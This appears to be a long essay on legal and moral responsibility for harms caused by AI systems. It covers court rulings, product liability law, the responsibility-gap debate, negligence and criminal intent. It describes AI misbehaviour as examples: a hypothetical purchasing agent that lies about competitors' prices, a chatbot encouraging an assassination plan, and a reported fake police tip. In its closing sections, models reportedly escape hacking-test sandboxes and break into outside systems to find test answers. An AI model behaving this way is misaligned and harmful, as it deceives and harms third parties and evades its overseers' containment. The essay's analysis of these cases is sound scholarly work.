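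But a Berlin court reached the opposite result four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company complained that Google's AI answers named its trademarks when users asked for cheap imitations. In LG Berlin II (2026), the judges found that Google only creates the technical conditions for showing what other sites contain, and neither steers the content of the answers nor presents them as its own commercial communication. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers this view and warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could lead to overly restrictive moderation.

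The two rulings are legally compatible because liability under EU trademark law depends on whether a company uses a sign in its own marketing, and liability for defamation-type claims doesn't. The Berlin texts also summarised what the linked sites actually offered, while the Munich text contained invented claims. But the courts disagree about control, since the Munich court considered Google's influence over its algorithms enough, whereas the Berlin court required influence over the particular text.

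These German orders required companies to stop making certain statements. Compensation is harder to get because German law generally requires fault for it. American defamation law also requires fault. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes, although a similar argument failed in Munich.

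Even without damages, such rulings are expensive to comply with because of the volume of output. Schneier cites tests in which about 10 per cent of Overviews contained mistakes and, from more than five trillion searches a year, estimates 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure must be too high, because it assumes every search produces an Overview, and most errors harm nobody. Still, a company that must check each complaint against the sources would need either a large complaints department or far fewer errors.

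### The system as a defective product

A person injured by an AI system may not need to establish whose statement the output was. A product liability claim depends on whether the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect and whether that caused the harm.

The European Union's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It replaces the 1985 directive and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. When judges decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to go on learning after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

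A developer can no longer defend itself by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the software was still under the developer's control. Courts can also order a defendant to disclose evidence. When the technology is so complex that a defect would be excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume one if the claimant shows that it is likely, so the claimant does not have to explain how the model went wrong.

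Foresight still matters to some extent, because companies can still use the old defence that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state excludes it. A laboratory would struggle to use this defence for a tendency that published tests had already revealed.

The directive protects individuals against death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover a business that loses money, so it would not help the bakery that the café chain's purchasing agent deceived. If the same agent had ordered a contaminated ingredient, a poisoned customer might have a claim, though a claim against the food's producer would be easier.

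American product liability law is mainly state law, and courts have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024. She argued that the service's design was dangerous for children. The company replied that its chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was protected speech, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

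The judge's distinction resembles the one in *Winter* between a mushroom guide and a pilot's chart, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a design issue, but a chatbot's tendency to encourage dependence is a design feature that appears only in what it writes. No jury decided where the line falls, because Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement may compensate a family, but it does not establish whether the product was defective, and the company usually avoids having to explain itself in public.

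The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, brought similar claims against OpenAI in a California court. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and plead defective design and negligence. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, citing his violations of the terms of use and the many times ChatGPT had urged him to seek help. These arguments concern causation and the user's conduct, so OpenAI did not need to describe ChatGPT as an independent actor.

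The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would define every AI system as a product under federal law. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, and would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect.

The bill's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a laboratory could not argue that a tendency to bluff was no part of its design because nobody had put it there. But a claimant alleging careless design would normally have to prove that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. For a model with billions of internal numbers, that probably means pointing to a different training method, a safer competitor or an earlier version that behaved better.

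Unlike the European directive, the bill counts financial loss as harm. It would require foreign developers to register an agent in the United States, and would let a court hold the deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which would end part of what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

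### Autonomy as an excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars only the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies when a claimant alleges that AI caused harm and sues someone who developed, modified or used it. The law would have ruled out Air Canada's suggestion and the first argument in Hamm.

Defendants keep their other defences, so they can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and present evidence that somebody else, including the claimant, was at fault. The law also does not create a new right to sue, so the claimant first needs an ordinary claim such as negligence.

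Suppose the bakery sued the café chain in California for negligence. The chain could not argue that nobody was responsible because its agent had decided to lie. It could still argue that no reasonable café owner would have expected purchasing software to invent a competitor's quote, and it might use the same evidence about how the model works. The bakery would benefit because the argument would then be about what the chain knew, tested and supervised.

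### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has taken a similar position but has not proposed a similar statute. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he accused companies of describing agents in human terms to escape liability for outcomes they caused. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thought existing law should be tried before Congress writes more.

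In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan compares this with Ferguson's record. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, and as chair he had the order withdrawn. The two positions are compatible, since he objected to punishing a developer for what users might do with its tool before anyone had shown real harm. By late September the FTC had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It reportedly covers their safety controls, their handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

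Ferguson's comparison works for a tool that does what it is told. The café manager told her agent to cut costs, and it did, but she did not tell it to lie. A court therefore needs another reason to hold the chain responsible for the lie, such as the chain's influence over the agent or its profit from the deception, and the German courts supplied one.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for "the creators" to be liable "for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that puts liability on developers. The chatbot cases so far have mostly put it on deployers. Air Canada and the cosmetic practice deployed models they had not built, while Google was both developer and deployer.

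Relying on liability also requires liability law to cover the harm. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, which summarises a Bloomberg report). The main American hacking statute, for example, requires intent. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using a model should pay. Members of Congress have responded with bills that would add grounds for suing developers, including Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would not require the developer to have been careless.

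Weil's objection is a serious problem for Bessent's position but doesn't defeat it, because Congress could fill the gaps in liability law without adopting detailed safety rules. The objection also counts against Ferguson's wish to wait. Until someone is harmed and finds that no legal claim fits, the threat of lawsuits gives companies little reason to prevent that kind of harm.

### What the courts require and what they skip

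Apart from the Berlin judges, courts have accepted control over the AI system as a whole as enough, without requiring control over the particular output. Whether they also require foresight depends on the claim and the remedy the claimant seeks.

| Condition | Company's own statement | Defective product | California's AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Power to launch, adjust or withdraw the system | Having made the product or substantially changed it | Leaves the rules of the underlying claim in place |
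| Foresight | Unnecessary for a German order to stop; part of proving carelessness in *Moffatt* | Largely unnecessary in the EU; needed for some claims under the AI LEAD Act | Defendant may still say the harm was unforeseeable |
| Identity | Usually plain from the name on the website | Necessary, though EU claimants can sometimes sue an importer instead | Necessary |
| Reach | Necessary | Necessary; the AI LEAD Act would add registered agents and stand-in deployers | Necessary |
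| Effect | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

Holding a company responsible without asking what it could foresee is easiest to justify when a court only orders it to stop, or when the benefit principle gives a reason to make it pay. Identifying defendants and reaching them has caused little trouble so far because they were an airline, a medical practice and some of the richest companies in the world.

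The evidence on whether liability changes behaviour is mixed, and no court in these cases had to find that it would. The cosmetic practice took its chatbot offline as soon as it received the consumer association's letter, a year before it lost in court. Google's summary about the Munich publisher eventually included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firms. But three months after the Munich ruling, the doctor in Aachen first wrote to Google about the same kind of error, and Google told him it would take no action.

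## The argument that no human can fairly be blamed

A court can order Google to take down a false summary without deciding whether anyone at the company deserves blame. Blame depends on control and foresight, and some philosophers argue that nobody may meet those conditions when an AI system has learned its behaviour. If they are right, a company could compensate the victim and explain publicly what went wrong, even though everyone who worked on the system was blameless.

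### Machines that learn on the job

The name "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias began with how responsibility for an ordinary machine passes from its maker to its user. The manual lists what the machine will do, and anyone who then uses it accepts responsibility for the result. For a candle, common knowledge of how candles behave takes the place of a manual, so a man who burns down his house with one is to blame. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

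No manual can list in advance what a machine will learn to do. Matthias's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. The maker of a learning system does not fix its behaviour, which depends partly on training and on experience after the sale.
3. The operator cannot predict that behaviour either, and often cannot supervise the system closely enough to correct it.
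4. Therefore, learning systems will do some harm for which it is not fair to blame anyone.

One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that adjusts itself to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer did not choose the settings that caused the delay and could not have known them. It also could not have finished training the lift at the factory. If a conference fills one floor for a week, the lift has to learn to wait there, and afterwards learn to stop waiting there. It learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors however well the manufacturer does its work.

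According to this argument, operators cannot fairly be blamed either, because they cannot follow or check what the system does. A system that controls sixteen lifts reacts too fast for a person to follow. Hospitals would use a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, so nobody there could check its answers.

The makers of the neural networks Matthias described could find out what a system had learned only by testing it, and the same is true for the makers of today's language models. His point about learning after the sale applies less widely. If a model's internal numbers stay fixed after release, the laboratory can at least test the exact model its customers will use, which the lift manufacturer could not do.

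Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he wanted morality and law to find a way to deal with the gap. He treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, but his argument undermines blame more than liability, since strict liability can apply even to a careful manufacturer.

### A robot war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial instead.

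The programmers deserve blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the military that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the military accepted the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither encouraged nor could predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

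The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that the same reasoning may apply to weapons that are merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because these weapons are supposed to select targets intelligently. He argues that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer does not control the choice and cannot fairly be punished for it. Sparrow also rules out blaming the machine, because he thinks something that cannot suffer cannot be punished.

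Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons at all, because in a just war somebody must be answerable for each death, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Having a human approve every attack would solve the problem for a while. He expected armies to eventually abandon this safeguard, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the communication links.

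The argument depends on what it means for a weapon to "really" choose. Sparrow says this takes more than unpredictability, but he leaves the sense in which the weapon could choose otherwise "somewhat mysterious". If the weapon is autonomous only in the engineer's sense, the artillery comparison holds and the officer is responsible. If it has full moral autonomy, it could deserve the blame itself. Sparrow therefore needs a weapon between the two, which he models on the child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control but too young to be fully responsible.

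*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. If an officer arms a child and the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible, because he knew this might happen and that he would be unable to stop it. That judgement is hard to reject, and it suggests that a weapon's limited autonomy does not excuse the person who sends it into battle. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also answers Sparrow, by looking to the military chain of command.

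### Gaps of other kinds

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call the problem Matthias and Sparrow found a culpability gap. In their example, a partly automated car crashes. The driver, the manufacturer, several software firms and a regulator all contributed, but none could have predicted or prevented the crash alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that large bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn.

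They distinguish this from three other gaps. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own conduct to each other. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient, even if it is correct and there is nothing to blame her for. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and when it failed, the contractors could not or would not say why.

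The active responsibility gap concerns what people do before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products make life more comfortable and that protecting users' privacy is not her job. If she is wrong about her job, she may well deserve blame, so this gap is a failure to take up a duty and does not show that nobody had one.

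Only one of the four gaps, the culpability gap, makes blame unfair. A hospital can choose a program whose results its doctors can explain, and a state can refuse to hire a contractor that keeps its methods secret. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that the gaps are connected and that no single technical or legal fix will close them all.

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that robots will cause harms for which people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves punishment. He calls this a retribution gap. He cites psychological research suggesting that people who see a serious wrong look for a culprit and want to punish the culprit in proportion to their guilt. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more harm, but robots cannot deserve punishment, and in many cases their makers will have been neither malicious nor reckless.

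Danaher admits that having no one to blame need not trouble a strict believer in retribution, since no guilty person goes free. But he worries that the public will pick a scapegoat. He thinks compensation is the easier problem, because strict liability or an insurance fund can provide it.

### Deciding to release an unpredictable system

A laboratory that cannot predict what its model will do still decides whether to sell it. It can test the model for longer, limit what it may do, or hold it back. Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative.

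*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not steer at the time, but few people would deny that he was responsible, because he knew about the risk and chose to drive. The chapter infers that responsibility does not require control over events once they have begun. A more cautious reading is that blame does require control, but control at an earlier moment can be enough. On either reading, Matthias's conclusion does not follow from his premises, because a maker who has no control over what a system does in a particular building may still have had complete control over whether it was installed there.

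Matthias replies that society cannot do without these systems. This is most convincing for the lung cancer program, because its patients have no pathologist to turn to. The designers deliberately made it err towards false alarms, since missing a cancer is worse. If it wrongly tells a healthy woman that she has cancer, she has been harmed, but the designers made a defensible choice and do not deserve blame. However, cases like this already exist outside AI. A good vaccine injures a few of the people who take it, and most people regard those injuries as misfortunes. The reply also covers only systems that people badly need, so it does not cover a café chain's AI agent for buying bread, which the chain could do without.

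### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Matthias sets a high standard for foresight. He says people are responsible only if they know "the particular facts" surrounding their action, and that statistical knowledge is not enough. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform close to their best is no guarantee against errors, he writes, so it does not settle who is responsible.

Ordinary blame rarely requires someone to have foreseen the particular harm. A drunk driver does not know which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, and most drunk drivers get home safely. People still blame him because he knew what kind of accident drunk drivers cause. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* applies this reasoning to AI. The owner of a self-driving car cannot predict a particular collision but knows that the car might hit a cyclist. Not knowing this would also be a failing, because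 people who use a dangerous thing have a duty to find out what it can do.

Statistics also become more informative as a system is used more widely. Suppose a model in testing invents a competitor's quote in one negotiation in a thousand. The owner of one café might reasonably hope this will never happen to her. A laboratory whose customers use the model for 100,000 negotiations should expect about a hundred such lies. It can be practically certain that there will be victims, even though it doesn't know who they will be.

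If foreseeing that an AI system might do something bad were enough for blame, no maker could ever be innocent, because everyone can foresee that. In his paper on retribution, Danaher argues that people do not call it reckless to make a useful device merely because it could cause harm, and that it would be unfair to start doing so with robots whose behaviour lies beyond their designers' reasonable expectations. A sensible test is whether the foreseeable harm was specific enough to suggest a precaution. A firm that foresees its agent lying about competitors' prices could require evidence for every quote, whereas foreseeing only that the agent may misbehave suggests no particular precaution.

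Foreseeing a harm also does not make someone blameworthy if the risk was reasonable. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI systems to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though nobody was negligent, and society accepts this if engineers have reduced the risk as far as they can and have not imposed it unfairly on particular people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that reasonable care is far better understood for bridges than for AI, where people still dispute what it requires. If they are right, a laboratory and its critics may both be unable to tell whether a release is careless. This makes blame uncertain in some cases, but a laboratory that skips tests its competitors run is still plainly careless.

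*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes to Matthias that there may be a responsibility gap if nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences.

### What blame for the release leaves out

Defenders of the gap can accept that someone is often to blame for releasing a system too early. They can still argue that this blame is less than the harm calls for, and that it is for the early release rather than for the harm itself.

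Danaher's argument concerns how much blame people deserve. He reserves retributive blame, the kind that justifies punishment, for people who intended a harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. Even if a robot's makers have some connection to what it does, that connection may be too weak to justify blaming them for the full gravity of the harm. Large teams build these systems, so whatever blame remains must be divided among many people, none of whom controlled the result.

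He returns to the subject in Danaher (2022), *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, where he argues that there is a moral distance between delegating a decision and making it. Delegating can be blameless even when the result is bad. For example, two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide their land may do well to hire an arbitrator, even if the arbitrator divides it badly. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci thinks that people who delegate keep all their responsibility. If a hospital's managers let a machine allocate their budget and something goes wrong, he sees no reason to treat them differently from managers who made the same allocation themselves.

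Di Nucci's view is too strict for managers who chose a well-tested system and were unlucky, because they took care that someone who made the same bad allocation by hand may not have taken. But the view fits managers who used the machine to avoid a decision that it was their duty to make.

The argument about size is weaker than it seems, because blame and harm often differ in size even when no AI is involved. An electrician who forgets to tighten one screw may burn down a hospital. He was careless for a few seconds, and people don't think he deserves the same punishment as an arsonist who killed as many people. They also don't conclude that someone else must share the blame.

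The claim that humans are blamed for something other than the apparent wrong is harder to dismiss. The bakery owner who lost money to the café chain's purchasing agent would complain that she was lied to. She can blame the software firm for letting an untrustworthy agent write to suppliers, but no human lied to her. The surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example died in what looks like a deliberate killing, but at most somebody was careless. A worker who loses a hand in a factory press does not have this problem, because the press did nothing that resembles an assault. An AI agent can do things that would be intentional wrongs if a person did them, and in those cases blaming someone for releasing the agent leaves nobody to blame for the apparent wrong itself.

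Matthias's conclusion holds in a narrower form. For some of what AI agents do, nobody deserves the blame that a human who did the same thing would deserve, though somebody may still deserve serious blame for making the act likely.

### Whether ordinary blame was ever so tidy

Matthias thinks that in ordinary life, unlike with learning machines, people can fairly trace a harm to whoever had control. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that AI produces responsibility gaps but denies that they are new or make matters much worse. In Gogoshin's view, people have never limited blame to what others controlled. They blame a careless driver who kills a child more than an equally careless driver who meets nobody on the road. Philosophers call this moral luck. In experiments, people also hold someone responsible for a vicious act even when told that prior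 causes fully determined it.

Moral luck also weakens the argument that the harm is too large for the blame any human deserves. Suppose two drivers are equally careless, but only one hits someone. If that driver deserves more blame, a laboratory may deserve more blame when its careless release turns out badly. If the drivers deserve equal blame, then blame for careless driving can fall short of the harm too, and the shortfall is not unique to AI.

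Gogoshin also doubts that blame does as much good as people suppose, and cites two examples from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to punish and fire assembly workers for mistakes, so workers hid them, and cars left the factory with several defects. The company then stopped blaming individuals and treated every reported problem as a chance to improve the process, and it became known for quality. Air traffic control adopted a similar policy, and its error rate fell sharply. Gogoshin proposes that the people affected by an AI system should share control before its release, by learning its error rate and agreeing to its use.

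The examples show that an organisation can learn from a failure without blaming an individual, but not that it would do so if nobody held the organisation to account. Toyota's customers could buy another make of car, but a laboratory whose model deceives suppliers may lose no customers, since the suppliers did not buy the model and the café chain paid less for bread.

Even if our practice of blaming people is flawed, adding AI agents to it can still do harm. Gogoshin notes that most people are fairly predictable because they respond to shared norms and to the prospect of blame, while AI systems cannot correct themselves in this way. If businesses replace employees with AI agents, more harm will come from systems that blame cannot directly influence, and the people behind them will have to restrain them.

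### Whether a gap would matter

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher's 2022 paper summarises the reasoning in two cases. If people can trace responsibility to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target either, then the demand for a culprit was mistaken and there is still no gap. More controversially, Tigard also thinks it may sometimes be appropriate to hold a machine responsible in a limited sense.

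The first half of this reasoning is sound, but the second half settles the matter partly by definition. Demanding a culprit is plainly a mistake when lightning kills a hiker, but less obviously so when an AI agent invents a quote, because the agent was pursuing a company's goal and the company profited. Matthias could agree that nobody is to blame and say that this is what worries him.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace it to a dispute that followed a 1962 essay by the philosopher Peter Strawson. On one view, people are responsible because of facts about them, such as what they controlled and knew, and blame is correct only if it matches those facts. On the other, which Strawson inspired, the practice of holding people responsible comes first, and being responsible means being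 a fitting target of reactions such as resentment. Among the seven authors whose arguments Oimann and Tollon examined, all those who believed in a responsibility gap held the first view.

This helps to explain why the debate has made little progress, but the gap remains even for those who prefer Strawson's view. Toddlers wouldn't deserve blame even if most people began to blame them, so his followers need to explain when resentment is fitting. Control and foresight are likely to matter in that explanation too. The practice of blaming could still change, for example if people came to expect a company's directors to answer for its agents.

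According to Gogoshin, Peter Königs argued in 2022 that gaps, if they exist, are no cause for great concern, partly because sanctions can be justified by their future effects and can satisfy the public's wish for justice even if no one deserves to suffer. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion. If a hiring program ignores women's applications, a programmer may be able to correct it without anyone being punished. Society can also affirm a dead soldier's worth without punishment, for example by holding a funeral.

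The relatives in Sparrow's example want to know why the soldier died. An inquiry might satisfy them even if it found nobody to blame, because it could require the officer to explain why she used the weapon and the manufacturer to explain what it had tested. Sparrow's demand that someone answer for each death is therefore partly a demand for accountability, which people can meet without deserving blame.

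In a 2022 paper, Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps, namely those that arise when machines make tragic choices, in which every option violates a serious moral claim. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. Whatever they chose, they might feel guilty, and others might blame them unfairly. Delegating such choices to a reliable machine would spare people this burden, and the machine, unlike a human arbitrator, would not suffer from it. But this helps only if people don't then trace the blame back to a human.

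Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. He also considers the objection that companies would use machines to hide their part in a harm. After its algorithms helped advertisers reach antisemites, for example, Facebook promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had happened. A hospital that gives its ventilator decisions to a machine should therefore still have to explain which machine it chose and how that machine ranks patients. Most business decisions are not tragic, and the café chain could have avoided lying to its bakery without committing an equally serious wrong.

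### The purchasing agent with a known fault and an unknown one

Suppose the laboratory had published tests in which its model invented competitors' quotes. By Sparrow's reasoning about disclosed limitations, much of the responsibility then passes to whoever used the model anyway. The software firm should have read the tests, and it could have required a human to approve any message that mentioned a rival's price. Instead it let the agent send messages unread, so although no human lied, the firm deserves blame for exposing suppliers to a fault it had reason to expect. The laboratory may share the blame if it could easily have reduced the fault before release. The café manager probably does not share it, unless somebody had told her about the tests.

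Even if no tester had ever seen a model lie in a negotiation, the firm could have foreseen that one might. Language models learn from human writing, which contains much bluffing, and buyers under pressure to cut costs have always been tempted to lie. The firm would deserve less blame than if it had ignored published evidence, but the lack of a precedent would not fully excuse it.

A responsibility gap requires a failure that is harder to foresee. Suppose the agent is honest but starts writing its order numbers in a new format. The bakery's accounting software misreads part of each number as a discount, and the bakery undercharges the chain for months. The laboratory, the software firm and the bakery had all tested their systems properly, and nobody had seen a similar failure. They knew that some billing error was possible, but not what kind to guard against. In this case, Matthias is right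 that it would be unfair to blame anyone.

The chain should still return the money, since it got bread for less than the agreed price. The software firm should find out what happened and tell its other customers. Once it has done so, the next firm whose agent behaves this way will have a much weaker excuse, as a dog's owner does after the first bite. How long such a gap lasts therefore depends on whether firms report strange failures. It also depends on how often laboratories replace their models, because a new version may fail in ways the old one never did.

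## Offences and wrongs that require foresight or intent

The bakery could hardly sue the software firm for negligence over the mix-up in order numbers, because no reasonable firm would have guarded against it. Many other legal wrongs depend on what somebody knew, expected or wanted, and some require more than carelessness. When an AI agent causes harm, there may be nobody with the required state of mind.

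### How much care negligence law demands

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that this depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the size of the loss that would follow (L), and the burden of taking precautions (B). Lawyers write his test as B < P × L, meaning that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P has to be the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability.

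Suppose the software firm's purchasing agents lie about competitors' prices 100 times a year. If each lie costs a supplier $2,000 on average, suppliers lose $200,000 a year. The firm could install an automatic check that blocks any quote not supported by a document, and also pay people to review the messages.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Lies prevented | Loss prevented | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
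| Automatic check | $30,000 | 80 of 100 | $160,000 | Yes |
| Human review, added to the check | $100,000 | 15 of the remaining 20 | $30,000 | No |

The automatic check costs less than human review and catches more lies, and once it is running, reviewers have few left to find. Human review would be worth its cost if the firm had no automatic check. It catches three lies in four, so by itself it would prevent 75 lies and save suppliers $150,000.

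The firm therefore installs the check and hires nobody. Its agents still tell 20 lies a year, which cost suppliers $40,000, and none of those suppliers can win a negligence claim because the firm took all the care it owed them. If the firm's business grows tenfold and the cost of review grows with it, the suppliers' yearly loss rises to $400,000 and the firm is still not negligent. Courts examine how carefully a firm ran its agents and seldom consider whether it should have run so many.

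Judges and juries rarely do this sum, and some losses have no sensible price. For AI systems, the probability is usually the hardest number to find. A firm has to estimate it from tests, and it may change with the next version of the model. A firm can't escape liability by refusing to test, because courts judge it by what a reasonable firm would have found out. But if even a reasonable firm would have put the probability at almost zero, as with the order numbers, the firm had no duty to take even a cheap precaution.

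### When nobody has a guilty mind

Deceit and most serious crimes require more than carelessness. Prosecutors usually have to prove *mens rea*, Latin for a guilty mind, and many American criminal codes recognise four grades of it. People act with purpose if they want the result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain of it. They are reckless if they are aware of a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. They are negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

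A traveller who takes the wrong suitcase from an airport carousel does what a thief does, and is innocent only because she believes the suitcase is hers. If the law did not require a guilty state of mind, a mistake like this could make someone a criminal.

A person who commits a crime through someone innocent is still guilty of it. A poisoner who gets an unsuspecting nurse to give the fatal dose is guilty of murder, and the nurse is not. By the same reasoning, a man who orders an AI agent to break into a bank's computers is guilty of the break-in. Guilt is harder to assign when he asked for something lawful and the agent did something that would be a crime if a person did it. In October 2026, for example, Stanciuc reported that Anthropic's models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A person who knowingly did that could face prosecution, but if no employee knew about the tip,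 nobody had the knowledge that the offence requires.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) extends the problem to crimes in the physical world. AI agents can already hire people through online labour platforms. One advertisement from February 2026, written as if by an agent, was for someone to bring the agent's user a cold Pepsi at a door in Barcelona. An agent with an illegal plan could divide it into harmless-looking errands, without the user or the people running the errands knowing they were part of a crime.

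Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise", and police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who had encouraged him this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Chail intended the crime and a court sentenced him for it, so accountability was missing only for the encouragement.

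### The intrusions of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned down. It was both developer and deployer, because it had built the models and was running them itself. OpenAI meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but they got out and, without being told to, entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

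According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's attorney general alleges that about 700 agents took part in an attack over two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reached five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

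OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review records of its own cybersecurity tests. The company found that several Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some of the test environments connected. Both companies meant to contain their hacking tests, but OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards, whereas Anthropic described its error as an accident. That difference may matter a great deal to a prosecutor, even if it matters little to the affected organisations.

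### Why the hacking law is hard to apply

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, dates from 1986. Among other things, it makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to steal test answers, that offence would have been fairly simple to prove. But the evidence suggests that the employees wanted the models to stay where they were.

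One provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but not for the access. The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might violate this provision by giving a highly capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards disabled and some connection to the outside world. But a prosecutor who proved that OpenAI had ignored an obvious risk would still have to find someone who intended the break-in.

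One of their precedents shows the difficulty. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across thousands of American computers and crashed many of them. He had not meant to crash any, but an appeal court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's machines, and the law did not require him to have intended the damage. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its models to attack targets inside a test and stay out of everyone else's machines. The other precedent is a civil case against Porsche, which had deliberately sent an update to its customers' cars.

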